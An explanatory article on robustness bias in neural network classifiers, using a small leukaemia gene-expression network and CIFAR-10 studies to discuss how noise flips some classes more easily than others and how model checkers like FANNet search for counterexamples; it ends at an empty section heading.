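# Robustness bias in neural network classifiers: when noise flips some classes more easily than others

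## What it means for one class to be easier to flip

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats and lorries, or blood samples by disease. A neural network classifier learns to do this from examples with known answers, and developers mostly judge it by its accuracy, the share of new examples it gets right. Accuracy on clean examples doesn't measure how well the classifier handles inputs that are slightly off, as real measurements usually are. A tiny disturbance can change the classifier's answer for an input very close to the edge of its class, while other inputs can change a good deal before the answer does.

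A trained classifier has robustness bias when smaller changes are enough to flip inputs of one class than inputs of another. This can happen even when the classifier makes no errors. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the term, illustrates this with a toy classifier that labels every point correctly. An attacker limited to changes of a fixed size can flip 70% of the points in one subgroup but only 30% in another. With a different dividing line that also classifies every point correctly, the same attacker can flip 30% of each subgroup.

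Large image classifiers show the same imbalance. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 17 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. All 17 had been trained to resist disturbances, and "cat" was the least protected class in 76% of them.

### A small leukaemia classifier

The basic terms are easiest to explain with a network small enough to describe in full. Its data come from *Molecular Classification of Cancer* (Golub, Slonim and colleagues, 1999), which measured gene activity in patients with acute leukaemia. The two main forms of the disease are acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL), which arises from the precursors of lymphoid blood cells, and acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), which arises from the precursors of myeloid cells. They look much alike under the microscope but need different drugs, and no single test at the time could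 reliably tell them apart. The training set has 38 samples (27 ALL and 11 AML), and a separate test set has 34 (20 ALL and 14 AML).

Naseer's 2024 TU Wien dissertation, *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, describes a network trained on these samples. Each sample has 7,129 gene measurements, of which a selection method kept five, favouring genes that predict the disease well and duplicate one another little. The network first rescales the five values using the mean and standard deviation of the training data. Each of the 20 neurons in its single hidden layer then computes a weighted sum of the rescaled values and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two output neurons, one per disease, compute weighted sums of those 20 results, and the network picks the disease with the larger output. It correctly classifies all the training samples and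 32 of the 34 test samples (94.12%).

Each patient's five measurements define a point in five-dimensional space. The ALL output is larger in one part of that space and the AML output is larger in another, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the classification changes. This boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at angles, because each hidden neuron contributes either nothing or an amount that changes linearly with its input.

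Noise is any bounded change to an input. It may be random, like the error of a laboratory instrument, or an attacker may choose it to do harm. A flip occurs when noise moves a correctly classified patient's input across the decision boundary, making the network's answer wrong. Patients the network already misclassifies cannot flip, so comparisons of noise tolerance normally include only those it classifies correctly. A counterexample is a specific noise pattern, within the allowed bound, that flips a specific patient. One counterexample refutes the claim that the patient is safe within that bound.

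An input's noise tolerance is the largest noise bound within which no noise pattern flips its classification. The tolerance of a class is the smallest tolerance among its inputs. So if the classifications of thirteen AML patients could withstand changes of 40% to their measurements and the fourteenth only 12%, the tolerance of the class would be 12%. That figure is right for a guarantee covering all fourteen patients, but it describes the class poorly because it depends on only one of them.

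For the leukaemia network, Naseer found no flips among the correctly classified test samples when the noise stayed within 11% of each measured value. Above that level, all the flips that appeared went from "Label 0" to "Label 1". Label 1 covers about 70% of the training samples, which identifies it as ALL. Noise therefore made the network misclassify AML as ALL but never the reverse, a pattern that the overall accuracy of 94.12% does not show.

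### Equal accuracy with unequal tolerance

A one-dimensional example shows that a class's accuracy does not determine its tolerance to noise. Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement, which is normally distributed in both classes. Class A has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while class B has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The classifier answers A below a boundary t and B above it.

When t is 4/3, it lies 4/3 standard deviations above the mean of A. It also lies 4/3 of B's larger standard deviations below the mean of B, since (4 − 4/3)/2 = 4/3. Each class therefore has 9.1% of its inputs on the wrong side of t, and comparing class accuracies would reveal no problem.

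Now let noise move every input by up to 0.5 in the direction that hurts. For A that means upwards, for B downwards. If Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, the errors under a worst-case shift of size s are

error of A = Φ(s − t)

error of B = Φ((t + s − 4)/2)

With t = 4/3 and s = 0.5, A's error rate rises to 20.2% and B's to 13.9%. Among the inputs the classifier got right before the shift, 12.2% of those in A flip, compared with 5.3% of those in B.

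A small shift flips only the inputs just inside the boundary. At 4/3, class A is twice as dense as class B because its members are packed into half the width, so a small shift flips more of them. Accuracy measures how many inputs are on the correct side of the boundary, but not how many are close to it.

Moving the boundary does not make the problem go away, as two other positions show.

| Boundary | Errors of A, clean and shifted by 0.5 | Errors of B, clean and shifted by 0.5 |
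|---|---|---|
| 4/3 (equal accuracy) | 9.1%, 20.2% | 9.1%, 13.9% |
| 1.66 (fewest errors overall) | 4.8%, 12.3% | 12.1%, 17.9% |
| 2 (midway between the means) | 2.3%, 6.7% | 15.9%, 22.7% |

The middle row assumes that both classes are equally common. With the boundary at 1.66, the two densities are equal, so a very small shift flips as many inputs of A as of B, but the accuracies differ by more than seven points. Between the two means, a single boundary gives equal accuracy, and a single, different boundary gives equal sensitivity to very small noise.

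*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) uses a similar example, also with two normally distributed classes of unequal spread. It proves that the linear classifier with the lowest average error makes more errors on the wider class, which agrees with the middle row. In the top row, though, the narrower class does worse. An auditor who finds that a class is hard to classify therefore cannot infer that it is easy to flip, or the reverse.

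### From "training bias" to "robustness bias"

Naseer's group originally called the leukaemia result "training bias". They obtained it with FANNet, a tool for exhaustive analysis of small networks that they first described in December 2019. The name reflected the group's explanation that noise pushed patients' classifications towards ALL because ALL made up most of the training data.

Nanda and colleagues introduced the term "robustness bias" in June 2020, in work on image classifiers. The term describes only the symptom. They believed they were the first to show that robustness differs between subgroups. They may well be right about large image networks and groups such as race and gender, but the leukaemia network had shown a difference between classes half a year earlier.

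The term "robustness bias" gradually replaced "training bias" in this work. Bhatti, Naseer and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal Approach to Identifying the Impact of Noise on Neural Networks*, still wrote of training bias when they returned to the leukaemia data. (They name Class B as the fragile class when discussing one graph and Class A when discussing the next, so Naseer is a better source for the direction of the flips.) A year later, Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023), in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, headed their definition "Training/Robustness Bias". The 2024 dissertation used only "robustness bias" for the same leukaemia experiment.

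A third term, "robust fairness", is used in research on adversarial training, which trains a classifier on deliberately altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. Shah and colleagues trace work on robust fairness to studies from 2021, one of which found that accuracy under attack could differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes. These gaps are closely related to robustness bias, but they include any difference in accuracy that existed before the attack.

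### The definitions, and where they fail

Nanda and colleagues define robustness bias for three things taken together: a dataset, a division of it into groups, and a classifier. Bias exists if the members of some group are significantly closer to a decision boundary, or significantly farther from it, than the inputs outside the group. The groups can be classes, but also people of different race or gender. For the absence of bias they give a formula. Let d(x) be the distance from input x to the nearest decision boundary. Then for any two groups P and Q, and for every distance τ above zero,

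Pr(d(x) > τ, given that x is in P and correctly classified) ≈ Pr(d(x) > τ, given that x is in Q and correctly classified)

For noise of any size, the same share of each group should be too far from the boundary to be flipped. With the boundary at 4/3, the two-class example fails this condition at every τ, always to the disadvantage of A. At τ = 0.5, 87.8% of A's correctly classified inputs are too far away to be flipped, compared with 94.7% of B's.

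With the boundary at 2, whether class B is more fragile than class A depends on the size of the noise. Noise of 0.5 flips 8.1% of the correct inputs of B and 4.5% of those of A, but noise of 2 flips 40.6% of B and 48.8% of A. The order reverses at a noise size of about 1.5. Average distance from the boundary does not settle the comparison, because the correct inputs of B are farther away on average than those of A (2.58 against 2.06), yet small noise flips a larger share of them. This supports Nanda and colleagues, who argue for measuring the share of safe inputs rather than the average distance when noise or attack is the concern. The formula also uses "approximately equal" without a threshold, so how large a gap must be to count is a matter of judgment.

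Naseer gives two definitions, while Nanda and colleagues give one. Under Naseer's first definition, a dataset exhibits robustness bias if and only if the regions of input space that belong to its classes are not equidistant from the decision boundary. However, only a trained classifier has a decision boundary, and retraining on the same data can produce a different one. The property therefore depends on both the data and the particular network.

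The distance from a region to a boundary is also not clearly defined. If it is the distance to the region's nearest point, the two normal classes are always equidistant, because both have members arbitrarily close to any boundary, and bias could never arise. If it is measured from the class means, the equidistant boundary is the one at 2. Naseer expects that with an equidistant boundary all classes "will likely be equally robust to noise", but in the example the shift of 0.5 adds 4.4 points to the error rate of A and 6.8 to that of B. The two error rates were already far apart before the shift. Equidistance would make the classes equally robust if they had the same shape and spread, which is a strong assumption about real data.

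Naseer's other definition concerns the network. Under a literal reading, a network is biased if noise within some bound never changes the answer for any correctly classified input of one class, but makes the network misclassify every correctly classified input of another. The two-class example would not qualify at any boundary, because a few members of each class always flip and many never do. Strictly speaking, no network that correctly classifies at least one input from each class could qualify, because the formal statement covers all noise up to the bound, including zero noise, which flips no inputs.

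Presumably nobody intends this reading, and the group's other papers contain softer versions. Naseer and colleagues required in 2023 that noise spare an input of one class and flip an input of the other "for a significantly large number of noise patterns". Bhatti and colleagues had earlier required only that inputs of one class be more likely to be misclassified. Both versions rightly allow for degrees, but they leave open what number is significantly large and which distribution of noise to use in computing the likelihood. The working meaning common to all these definitions is that one trained classifier tolerates noise better for some classes, or other groups of inputs, than for others. Testing for this requires specifying the classifier, the inputs, the kind and size of the noise, and a numerical score.

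The distance from an input to the nearest boundary is exactly its tolerance to worst-case noise, if both are measured the same way, but it does not determine the input's tolerance to random noise. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) illustrates this with pairs of inputs at the same distance from a curved boundary. Random noise is more likely to push an input across a boundary that bends around it than one that bends away, because more directions lead across. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) therefore looks for robustness bias with an average-case measure instead of distance. It found a CIFAR-10 classifier significantly more robust for frogs than for airplanes.

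*Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) measured an image's vulnerability by the number of steps an attack program needed to change the classifier's answer. In its experiment on an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, images at similar distances from the boundary differed in vulnerability, and some distant ones flipped in few steps. The number of steps measures how hard the search was, which bears on what an attacker with limited time can achieve. These results do not show that a distant image can flip under noise smaller than its distance, which is impossible by definition.

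### Accuracy gaps and unrepresentative data

Two other kinds of unevenness are easy to confuse with robustness bias. One is a gap in accuracy between classes, which can be very large even without noise. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports results for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network classified every image correctly in its best class but only 16% in its worst, even though the training data were balanced between classes.

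A class with a 16% error rate before noise is added will also do badly under noise, and this can be mistaken for low tolerance. The usual measure, class-wise robust accuracy, is the share of a class's inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack or noise, so it mixes initial error with noise tolerance. With the boundary at 2 and a shift of 0.5, robust accuracy is 93.3% for A and 77.3% for B, a gap of 16 points. But the gap is already 13.6 points without noise, so most of it does not reflect a difference in tolerance.

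Clean accuracy can also hide a real weakness. In *Fair SA* (2022), Joshi, Suau and colleagues altered the images given to common face recognition models and found disadvantages for certain subgroups that performance on the unaltered images had not revealed. In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), models with more equal accuracy across groups had a smaller average distance between inputs and the decision boundary, and so less tolerance to noise overall. This average doesn't show whether the difference in tolerance between the groups grows or shrinks, but the result is still a good reason to treat equal accuracy and equal tolerance as separate goals. Nanda and colleagues likewise call their notion of robustness bias "orthogonal and complementary" to traditional measures of fairness.

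Robustness bias also differs from unrepresentative data. Naseer distinguishes data bias, where a network generalises badly because its training was inadequate (a very small dataset, for example), from representation bias, where some classes are much rarer than others in the training set. Either may contribute to robustness bias, but both concern how a classifier was trained, whereas robustness bias concerns how the trained classifier behaves, and one can measure it without knowing anything about the training data.

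The leukaemia samples have another such flaw besides the visible imbalance of 27 to 11. According to the notes to Golub and colleagues' paper, all 27 ALL samples in the training set came from children, and all 11 AML samples came from adults. A network could score perfectly on these 38 samples partly by picking up differences between children and adults. In the test set, though, 10 of the 14 AML samples came from children.

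## Choosing which noise to test

Noise tolerance is always specific to a kind of noise, and the choice of noise can change which class looks fragile. Before searching for flips, an auditor must decide how the noise scales with the measurements, whether it is random or worst-case, which inputs it may change and how large it may get.

### Relative and norm-bounded noise

Relative noise changes each input by a percentage of its own value. If ε is the largest percentage allowed, the change to the value x_i is

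Δx_i = (e_i / 100) × x_i, with e_i between −ε and +ε

Naseer gives each gene its own whole-number percentage of noise. At 10% noise, a reading of 2,000 can end up between 1,800 and 2,200, and a reading of 200 between 180 and 220.

Norm-bounded noise puts a limit on the total size of the change, which the auditor adds after scaling the inputs. Three measures of size are common:

L1 = |Δx_1| + |Δx_2| + … + |Δx_n|

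L2 = √(Δx_1² + Δx_2² + … + Δx_n²)

L∞ = the largest of |Δx_1|, |Δx_2|, …, |Δx_n|

If all five leukaemia inputs change by 0.1, the noise has size 0.5 in L1, 0.22 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. An L∞ limit of 0.1 allows every change that an L1 or L2 limit of 0.1 allows, and many others, so tolerances in different norms are not comparable.

Real noise enters at the instrument, before any scaling, and Naseer prefers relative noise for this reason. But scaling only converts units, so a bound on the raw readings translates into a bound on the scaled values, and vice versa. If the network divides a gene's readings by a standard deviation of 2,000, a shift of 0.01 in the scaled value is a shift of 20 in the raw reading. The rules differ instead in how much noise they give to different genes and patients.

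| Rule | Largest change to one gene, in raw units | Same for every patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative noise of ε% | ε% of the patient's own reading | No |
| L∞ noise of δ, inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1 | δ × (highest − lowest reading of that gene) | Yes |
| L∞ noise of δ, inputs scaled by mean and standard deviation | δ × standard deviation of that gene | Yes |

### The leukaemia network under both kinds of noise

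Naseer compared relative and norm-bounded noise on the leukaemia network, using a model checker to compute the probability of a correct answer at each noise level. Relative noise rose to 20% in steps of 1%, and norm-bounded noise rose to 0.1 in steps of 0.01. Relative noise again reduced accuracy only for AML, and only above 11%. Norm-bounded noise reduced accuracy even at the smallest step, but the curves for AML and ALL coincided in all three norms, so the network showed robustness bias only under relative noise.

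Naseer suspects that the norm-bounded noise was unrealistically large, but the dissertation's two examples don't explain why its results differ from those for relative noise. The raw readings run from hundreds to thousands. In the dissertation's examples, a shift of 0.01 means 100 units on a reading of 10,000 and one unit on a reading of 100. Relative noise of 1% changes those readings by the same amounts, and the relative test went up to 20%, or 2,000 units on a reading of 10,000.

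The argument also relies on the scaled inputs running from 0 to 1. The dissertation describes them that way, but its scaling formula and noise algorithm both subtract the training mean and divide by the standard deviation. With that scaling, values can be negative or greater than 1, and 0.01 is a hundredth of a standard deviation. It isn't clear which scaling the comparison used.

A little algebra shows what would have to be true for both results to hold. Close to a given patient the network is linear, so the lead of the correct output over the wrong one changes by a fixed amount w_i for each raw unit of gene i. Let m be the patient's lead without noise, and let s_i be the number of raw units in one scaled unit of gene i. The patient flips once the noise can use up the lead:

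relative noise of ε%: (ε / 100) × Σ |w_i x_i| ≥ m

L∞ noise of δ: δ × Σ |w_i| s_i ≥ m

Suppose an AML patient flips at δ = 0.01 but not at ε = 11. Then Σ |w_i x_i| must be less than one eleventh of Σ |w_i| s_i. This means the patient's readings, weighted by their influence on the answer, must average less than an eleventh of the gene's standard deviation (or of its range, under the other scaling). For an ALL patient, whom even 20% relative noise does not flip, the limit is a twentieth. This could happen if the influential genes are barely expressed in these patients, since relative noise has little effect on a reading close to zero. But the condition is demanding, and a difference in scaling or in the network between the two runs would also explain the results. Anyone with the five readings per patient and the network's weights could check whether the condition holds.

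In five dimensions, the changes within an L2 limit fill only 16% of the volume that the same L∞ limit allows, yet the L2 and L∞ curves also coincided. Naseer also suggests that the network's low tolerance to norm-bounded noise hid the bias, which seems the better explanation. If both classes start to flip below the smallest step tested, the test can't show any difference in where they start. Repeating it in steps of 0.001 or less would fix this. Until someone does, the leukaemia result is evidence of bias under relative noise, but the norm-bounded result is not good evidence that there is no bias.

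### How relative noise can create a gap

Under relative noise, two patients with the same lead m have different tolerances if one has larger weighted readings, because the same percentage is then a larger change. A class that tends to have larger readings will therefore look more fragile.

If a classifier separates two classes at 200 on a single measurement, a patient at 150 and a patient at 250 are both 50 units from the boundary. Flipping the first patient's classification takes relative noise of about 33%, while flipping the second's takes 20%, so an auditor who tests at 25% will find that only the second patient's class is vulnerable.

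The choice of what to record also affects which class looks fragile. Suppose a laboratory sends 400 units of light into a sample and measures how much passes through. It could equally record the light absorbed, which is 400 minus the light transmitted. The first patient's value then becomes 250, the second's becomes 150, and the boundary stays at 200. The data contain the same information, but the first patient now flips at 20% and the second at 33%, so the class that looked fragile now looks like the sturdier one.

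Percentage noise may partly explain why AML flips first in the leukaemia network. It would if the five chosen genes, weighted by influence, have higher readings in AML than in ALL. A simple check is to compute Σ |w_i x_i| for each patient and compare the classes, or to repeat the test with each gene's noise bound fixed across all patients. If the gap between the classes disappears in the repeated test, it came from the percentages.

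Some instruments make larger errors on larger readings, so relative noise is a reasonable way to test classifiers that use their data. For these instruments, a class with high readings really is at greater risk. But the auditor needs evidence that the instrument behaves this way.

### Random and worst-case noise

Worst-case noise pushes an input straight towards the nearest part of the decision boundary, while random noise pushes it mostly sideways. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) calculated how far an input must move in a random direction to change class. If the boundary is flat, this is roughly √d times the worst-case distance, where d is the number of input values, because only about 1/√d of the movement is towards the boundary.

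The factor is about 2.2 for the five leukaemia genes and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. An image classifier can therefore withstand random noise dozens of times larger than the smallest successful attack. Fawzi and colleagues also studied an intermediate case, where an attacker can choose the worst change but only within m randomly chosen directions. The factor is then √(d/m), so it falls to 10 when the attacker controls 1% of the directions.

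With a flat boundary, the same factor applies to every class, so the order of the classes stays the same. The order can change when the boundary bends more around one class than another. The result for curved boundaries holds only if the curvature is small, and the permitted curvature shrinks as d grows.

The class that flips more easily can change when noise is stronger in some measurements than in others. Suppose inputs of class A lie 1 unit from the boundary along one measurement, and inputs of class B lie 1.5 units away along another. Worst-case noise with an L2 limit flips A first. Now suppose the instrument's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the first measurement and 1 on the second. These errors would flip 0.04% of class A readings and 6.7% of class B readings. A hospital concerned about instrument error should therefore focus on protecting B, although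 a defence against attacks should start with A.

The choice of noise also affects whether a gap between classes shows up at all. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the ordinary error of a linear regression model with its error under noise, using normally distributed inputs. If the model has to withstand all but a small fixed share of random noise, the difference vanishes as the number of input dimensions grows, but under worst-case noise it doesn't. The result is about average error, not classes, but it suggests that a high-dimensional classifier could pass a random-noise test for every class and still have a large gap between classes under attack.

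### Blur, frost and camera noise

Images also suffer disturbances that are neither attacks nor independent errors in each pixel. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard set of these "common corruptions", with five severity levels for each type. The paper treats performance on them as an average-case measure, whereas an attack looks for the worst case.

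The weakest class changes with the corruption. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, tested a 56-layer image network on CIFAR-10. The most vulnerable class was cat under attack but dog under most natural corruptions, and dog did far worse than the other classes with frost or coarse pixels. An auditor who tested this network only against attacks would have flagged the wrong class for most natural corruptions. Cat was also usually the weakest class under the worst-case score of Shah and colleagues, while automobile was most often the strongest.

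With random pixel noise, Benz and colleagues found that accuracy was much higher on frogs than on any other class, and that the network misclassified many other images as frogs. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, found the same pattern in four quite different image classifiers. They corrupted images to produce realistic labelling mistakes and recorded the labels the classifiers gave. Severe noise on CIFAR-10 often raised the share of images labelled "frog", whereas blur often raised the share labelled "cat". In one example, heavy noise makes a bird look like a frog in vegetation.

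High accuracy on a class under noise can mean that the class is the classifier's default answer. A program that answered "frog" to everything would score 100% on frogs at any noise level. The auditor should therefore count how often the classifier gives each answer, as well as how often it is right, and check which class the flipped inputs move to. In the leukaemia network, every flip is to ALL, so ALL may seem robust partly because it is the network's default answer.

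The default depends on the data too. Islam and colleagues found that changes in brightness hardly affected the balance of answers on CIFAR-10 but shifted answers on handwritten digits towards 8, while rotation shifted them towards 2. In Adult, a table of census records, missing values often shifted answers towards the majority class, but wrongly scaled values could shift them the other way. A test with one corruption is therefore weak evidence of another's effect.

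Training a network to resist attacks does not remove the unevenness between classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports results for four such training methods, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Three of the four are also designed to narrow the gap between classes.

| Training method | Random pixel noise: average, worst class | Colour changes: average, worst class |
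|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 74.2%, 49.3% | 69.9%, 53.6% |
| Fair-ARD | 75.7%, 53.8% | 69.6%, 52.1% |
| CFA | 70.9%, 49.8% | 64.7%, 47.9% |
| ABSLD | 74.8%, 54.7% | 69.4%, 55.4% |

The worst class trails the average by 20 to 25 points under pixel noise and by 14 to 17 under colour changes. Part of these gaps may already exist on clean images. Fair-ARD protects its worst class better than RSLAD does under pixel noise, but slightly worse under colour changes.

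*FairSAM* (2025) looks at how corrupted images affect demographic subgroups. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) adapts the common corruptions to medical images and applies them to MedMNIST v2, a collection of small biomedical images and scans. The paper's settings are a sensible starting point for auditing a medical classifier, provided the auditor breaks the results down by diagnosis.

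### Which inputs may change

Some inputs should not change. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) added random noise to medical and other data but left categories such as gender alone, since changing one would make the record describe a different person. They rounded the result where a measurement takes only whole numbers. For every other numeric input j, they drew the noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ × σ_j, where σ_j is the standard deviation of that input and σ sets the overall noise level. They also varied the share of values that received noise from a quarter to all.

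This rule avoids the problem with percentages, because the noise doesn't depend on the patient's own reading. But a gene's standard deviation across patients measures how much patients differ, which has little to do with how accurately the instrument reads the gene. A gene that separates AML from ALL very well will vary a lot between patients, so it will receive a lot of noise even if the instrument reads it accurately.

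The noise must also leave the correct answer intact. Islam and colleagues show that enough speckle can close up a handwritten 5 so that it looks like an 8, and it would be unfair to count the classifier's answer as a flip in that case. People can look at altered images and judge when the class stops being recognisable. Nobody can do this for gene readings, so the bound on the noise has to come from the instrument.

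### Setting the bound from the instrument

Scher and Trügler, in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, propose modelling the noise separately for each application, from sources such as measurement error, and letting it differ from one input to the next. In a laboratory, the direct way to do this is to measure the same samples several times, choosing samples from both classes and with both low and high readings. The spread of the repeats shows how the error grows with the reading. A common pattern has a fixed part a and a proportional part b:

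error at reading x = √(a² + (b × x)²)

Suppose a is 50 units and b is 5%. The error is then about 502 units (5%) at a reading of 10,000 and about 50 units (50%) at a reading of 100. A relative noise bound of 5% would be right for the first reading but ten times too small for the second, and a single bound in raw units would be badly wrong for one of them. The auditor can instead set the bound for each reading as a multiple of that reading's error.

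For random noise, the test draws errors from this model and counts the flips in each class. For worst-case noise, the multiple has to account for all five genes staying within their bounds at once. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, bounds of two standard deviations cover all five genes in only 79% of measurements, and covering 95% requires bounds of 2.57 standard deviations. Errors are often not independent, for instance when a weak sample lowers every reading. The noise should then move the genes together too, or the test will include combinations that the instrument never produces.

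The repeats also help interpret the leukaemia network's 11% tolerance. If repeated readings of a gene have a standard deviation of 3%, all five genes stay within 11% in 99.9% of measurements, and instrument noise is hardly a concern. If the standard deviation is 10%, all five stay within 11% in only 21% of measurements. Most measurements would then fall outside the range in which Naseer found no flips, and the difference in how easily noise flips AML and ALL would start to matter for patients.

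## Finding counterexamples in small networks by exhaustive search

After choosing a kind of noise and a bound, the auditor needs to find out which inputs that noise can flip. Random trials will find flips if they are common, but a thousand trials without a flip don't prove that none exists. A model checker can prove that no flip exists. It takes a formal description of a system and a property the system should have, then searches every state the system can reach. The result is either a proof that the property always holds or a counterexample.

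In *FANNet* (2019), Naseer, Minhas and colleagues applied this technique to the leukaemia network. They believed they were the first to use model checking to study a network's noise tolerance and bias.

### The FANNet procedure

FANNet relies on a model checker called nuXmv, which can reason about numbers as well as true-or-false statements. The procedure has five steps.

1. Translate the trained network into nuXmv's language, including the weights, the rescaling of the gene readings and the rule for picking the larger output.
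2. Run this formal model on the test samples without noise, and confirm that it gives the same answers as the network.
3. Take a patient whom the network classifies correctly and a wide noise range, such as ±40%. Let nuXmv choose any whole percentage in that range for each gene, and ask it to prove that the answer is always correct.
4. If nuXmv returns a counterexample, record the noise pattern, exclude it from the property and ask again, so that the next counterexample is a new one.
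5. Narrow the range and repeat until nuXmv proves that no counterexample remains. The widest range that passes for every patient is the network's noise tolerance.

When nuXmv chooses the noise, it has to account for every possible choice before it can report a proof, rather than drawing noise at random. The pseudocode in Naseer's dissertation is misleading here because it draws the noise with a function called "rand". It also wrongly sets the "no counterexamples" flag in the branch where the property fails. The numbered explanation next to the pseudocode has the correct logic and is the better guide for rebuilding the tool.

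The check in step 2 covers only clean samples, so it would miss a translation error in a hidden neuron that is inactive for all of them. Such an error could produce false flips or hide real ones. Comparing the model with the network on a few thousand noisy inputs as well would take very little computation.

FANNet saves time by trying each noise pattern it finds for one patient on the remaining patients, then excluding that pattern from the searches for those patients. The auditor must therefore record every patient that a pattern flips, not just the one for whom nuXmv found it. Otherwise patients early in the file will seem more fragile than later ones, and if the file lists patients class by class, the difference will look like robustness bias.

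### How the number of cases grows

Naseer illustrates the formal model with a toy network that has two inputs and two classes. Noise adds either 0 or 1 to each input, so there are four noise patterns. The model has a starting state and one state for each pairing of a noise pattern with an answer, which makes 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 states. It allows a transition from the starting state to each of the other eight, and from each of those eight to all eight, itself included. That makes 8 + 64 = 72 transitions. With P noise patterns and C classes, the general formulas are

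states = 1 + P × C

transitions = P × C × (P × C + 1)

Hidden neurons add no states, because the model goes directly from the noisy input to the output. The noise patterns make the model large. At ±11%, the noise on each of the five leukaemia genes can take 23 whole-percent values, from −11 to +11, so there are 23⁵ patterns, or about 6.4 million. At ±40% there are 81⁵, or about 3.5 billion. By the formulas, even the ±11% model has 12.9 million states and about 166 trillion transitions.

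Naseer's second medical network shows how this growth affects running time. It has 622 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and uses 13 patient attributes to predict whether the blood vessels are narrowing, a sign of heart disease. Naseer added noise only to the four continuous attributes.

| Noise range | Noise patterns | States in FANNet's model | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
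| ±1% | 81 | 163 | 7 minutes |
| ±2% | 625 | 1,251 | 3.8 hours |
| ±10% | 194,481 | 388,963 | over 24 hours |

Seven minutes is a very long time for 81 patterns, which an ordinary program could run through the network in far less than a second. Even the 194,481 patterns at ±10% need only about 120 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a fraction of a second. The leukaemia network needs about 140 multiplications per pattern, so trying all 3.5 billion patterns at ±40% would take about eight minutes per patient at a billion multiplications a second. For networks and noise like these, an auditor can test every pattern. This would also give an exact count of the patterns that flip each patient's classification, which FANNet does not provide.

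Naseer compared FANNet with exhaustive testing in MATLAB, on the leukaemia network with noise of up to 7%. Testing was much faster, but its time and memory grew more steeply as the noise range widened. The test program stored every noise pattern in a matrix before it started testing, which explains at least some of the memory growth. A loop that generated one pattern at a time would need almost no memory.

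Exhaustive search becomes impossible as the noise steps get finer or the number of inputs grows. Steps of 0.1% within ±11% would give 527 billion noise patterns on five genes. Whole-percent noise of ±11% on 13 inputs gives about 5 × 10¹⁷. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, allowing three noise levels for each gives a number of patterns with 1,466 digits.

### Symbolic noise in FANNet+

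FANNet+, which Naseer and colleagues described in 2023, treats the noise as a bounded unknown instead of listing the noise patterns, so all the states with the same output class can merge into one. This shrinks the toy model from 9 states to 3 (the starting state and one per class) and from 72 transitions to 6.

The noise bound moves into the property, which becomes "either the answer is always correct, or the noise at some point exceeds the bound". A counterexample must therefore be a wrong answer caused by noise within the bound. This property is harder to check, but the smaller model makes the check easier overall.

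Merging states with the same label is safe in this model because every noisy state leads to the same set of states. In model checking generally, merging can be risky because two states with the same label may lead to different states. The network also computes its answer in a single pass without loops, so a search over paths of two states is complete.

Naseer points out that a network with many classes needs only two answer states, "correct" and "misclassified", which are enough to find the noise tolerance. An auditor looking for robustness bias also needs to know which class the input flips to and can find out by running the network on each counterexample.

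A symbolic search can deal with billions of noise patterns at once because the network is linear once the solver has fixed which hidden neurons are active. Looking for a flip then means solving a set of linear inequalities. The leukaemia network's 20 hidden neurons have about a million on-off combinations, but few of these can occur. Each neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary, and 20 such boundaries can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 21,700 pieces. Widening the noise range from ±11% to ±40% multiplies the number of whole-percent patterns by more than 500 but does not change this limit.

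FANNet+ was up to 8,000 times faster than FANNet. On the leukaemia network, the time fell from about 2.4 hours to less than a second. On the heart disease network, FANNet+ took between 3 and 15 seconds for the ranges in the table above. But FANNet was very slow to begin with, and trying every whole-percent pattern would still be faster than FANNet+ for the heart disease network.

### What more counterexamples add

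Because FANNet+ is faster, it also finds more counterexamples in the same time. In five minutes on the heart disease network, FANNet found between 15 and 117 counterexamples, depending on the noise range, and FANNet+ found between 100 and 2,181.

A longer list of counterexamples is more likely to include rare flips. On the leukaemia network, FANNet found no counterexample with positive noise on the fifth gene, which suggested that the network was insensitive to such noise, but FANNet+ found a few at ±40%. FANNet also found flips only from AML to ALL, while Naseer describes the FANNet+ results as showing "rarely any" in the other direction. If 2% of all counterexamples were of some rare kind, a random sample of 26 would miss them all 59% of the time, while a random sample of 706 would do so less than one time in a million.

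The checker returns whichever solution its search reaches first, rather than a random one, and the next solution may be very similar. In 2019, Naseer and colleagues said they were not trying to find every counterexample. So FANNet's search is exhaustive when it proves that no counterexample exists, but its list of counterexamples is partial and depends on the search order and the time limit. A single flip from ALL to AML proves that such flips are possible, but their share of the list is weak evidence of how common they are, and therefore a weak basis for a bias score.

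### Probabilities from Storm

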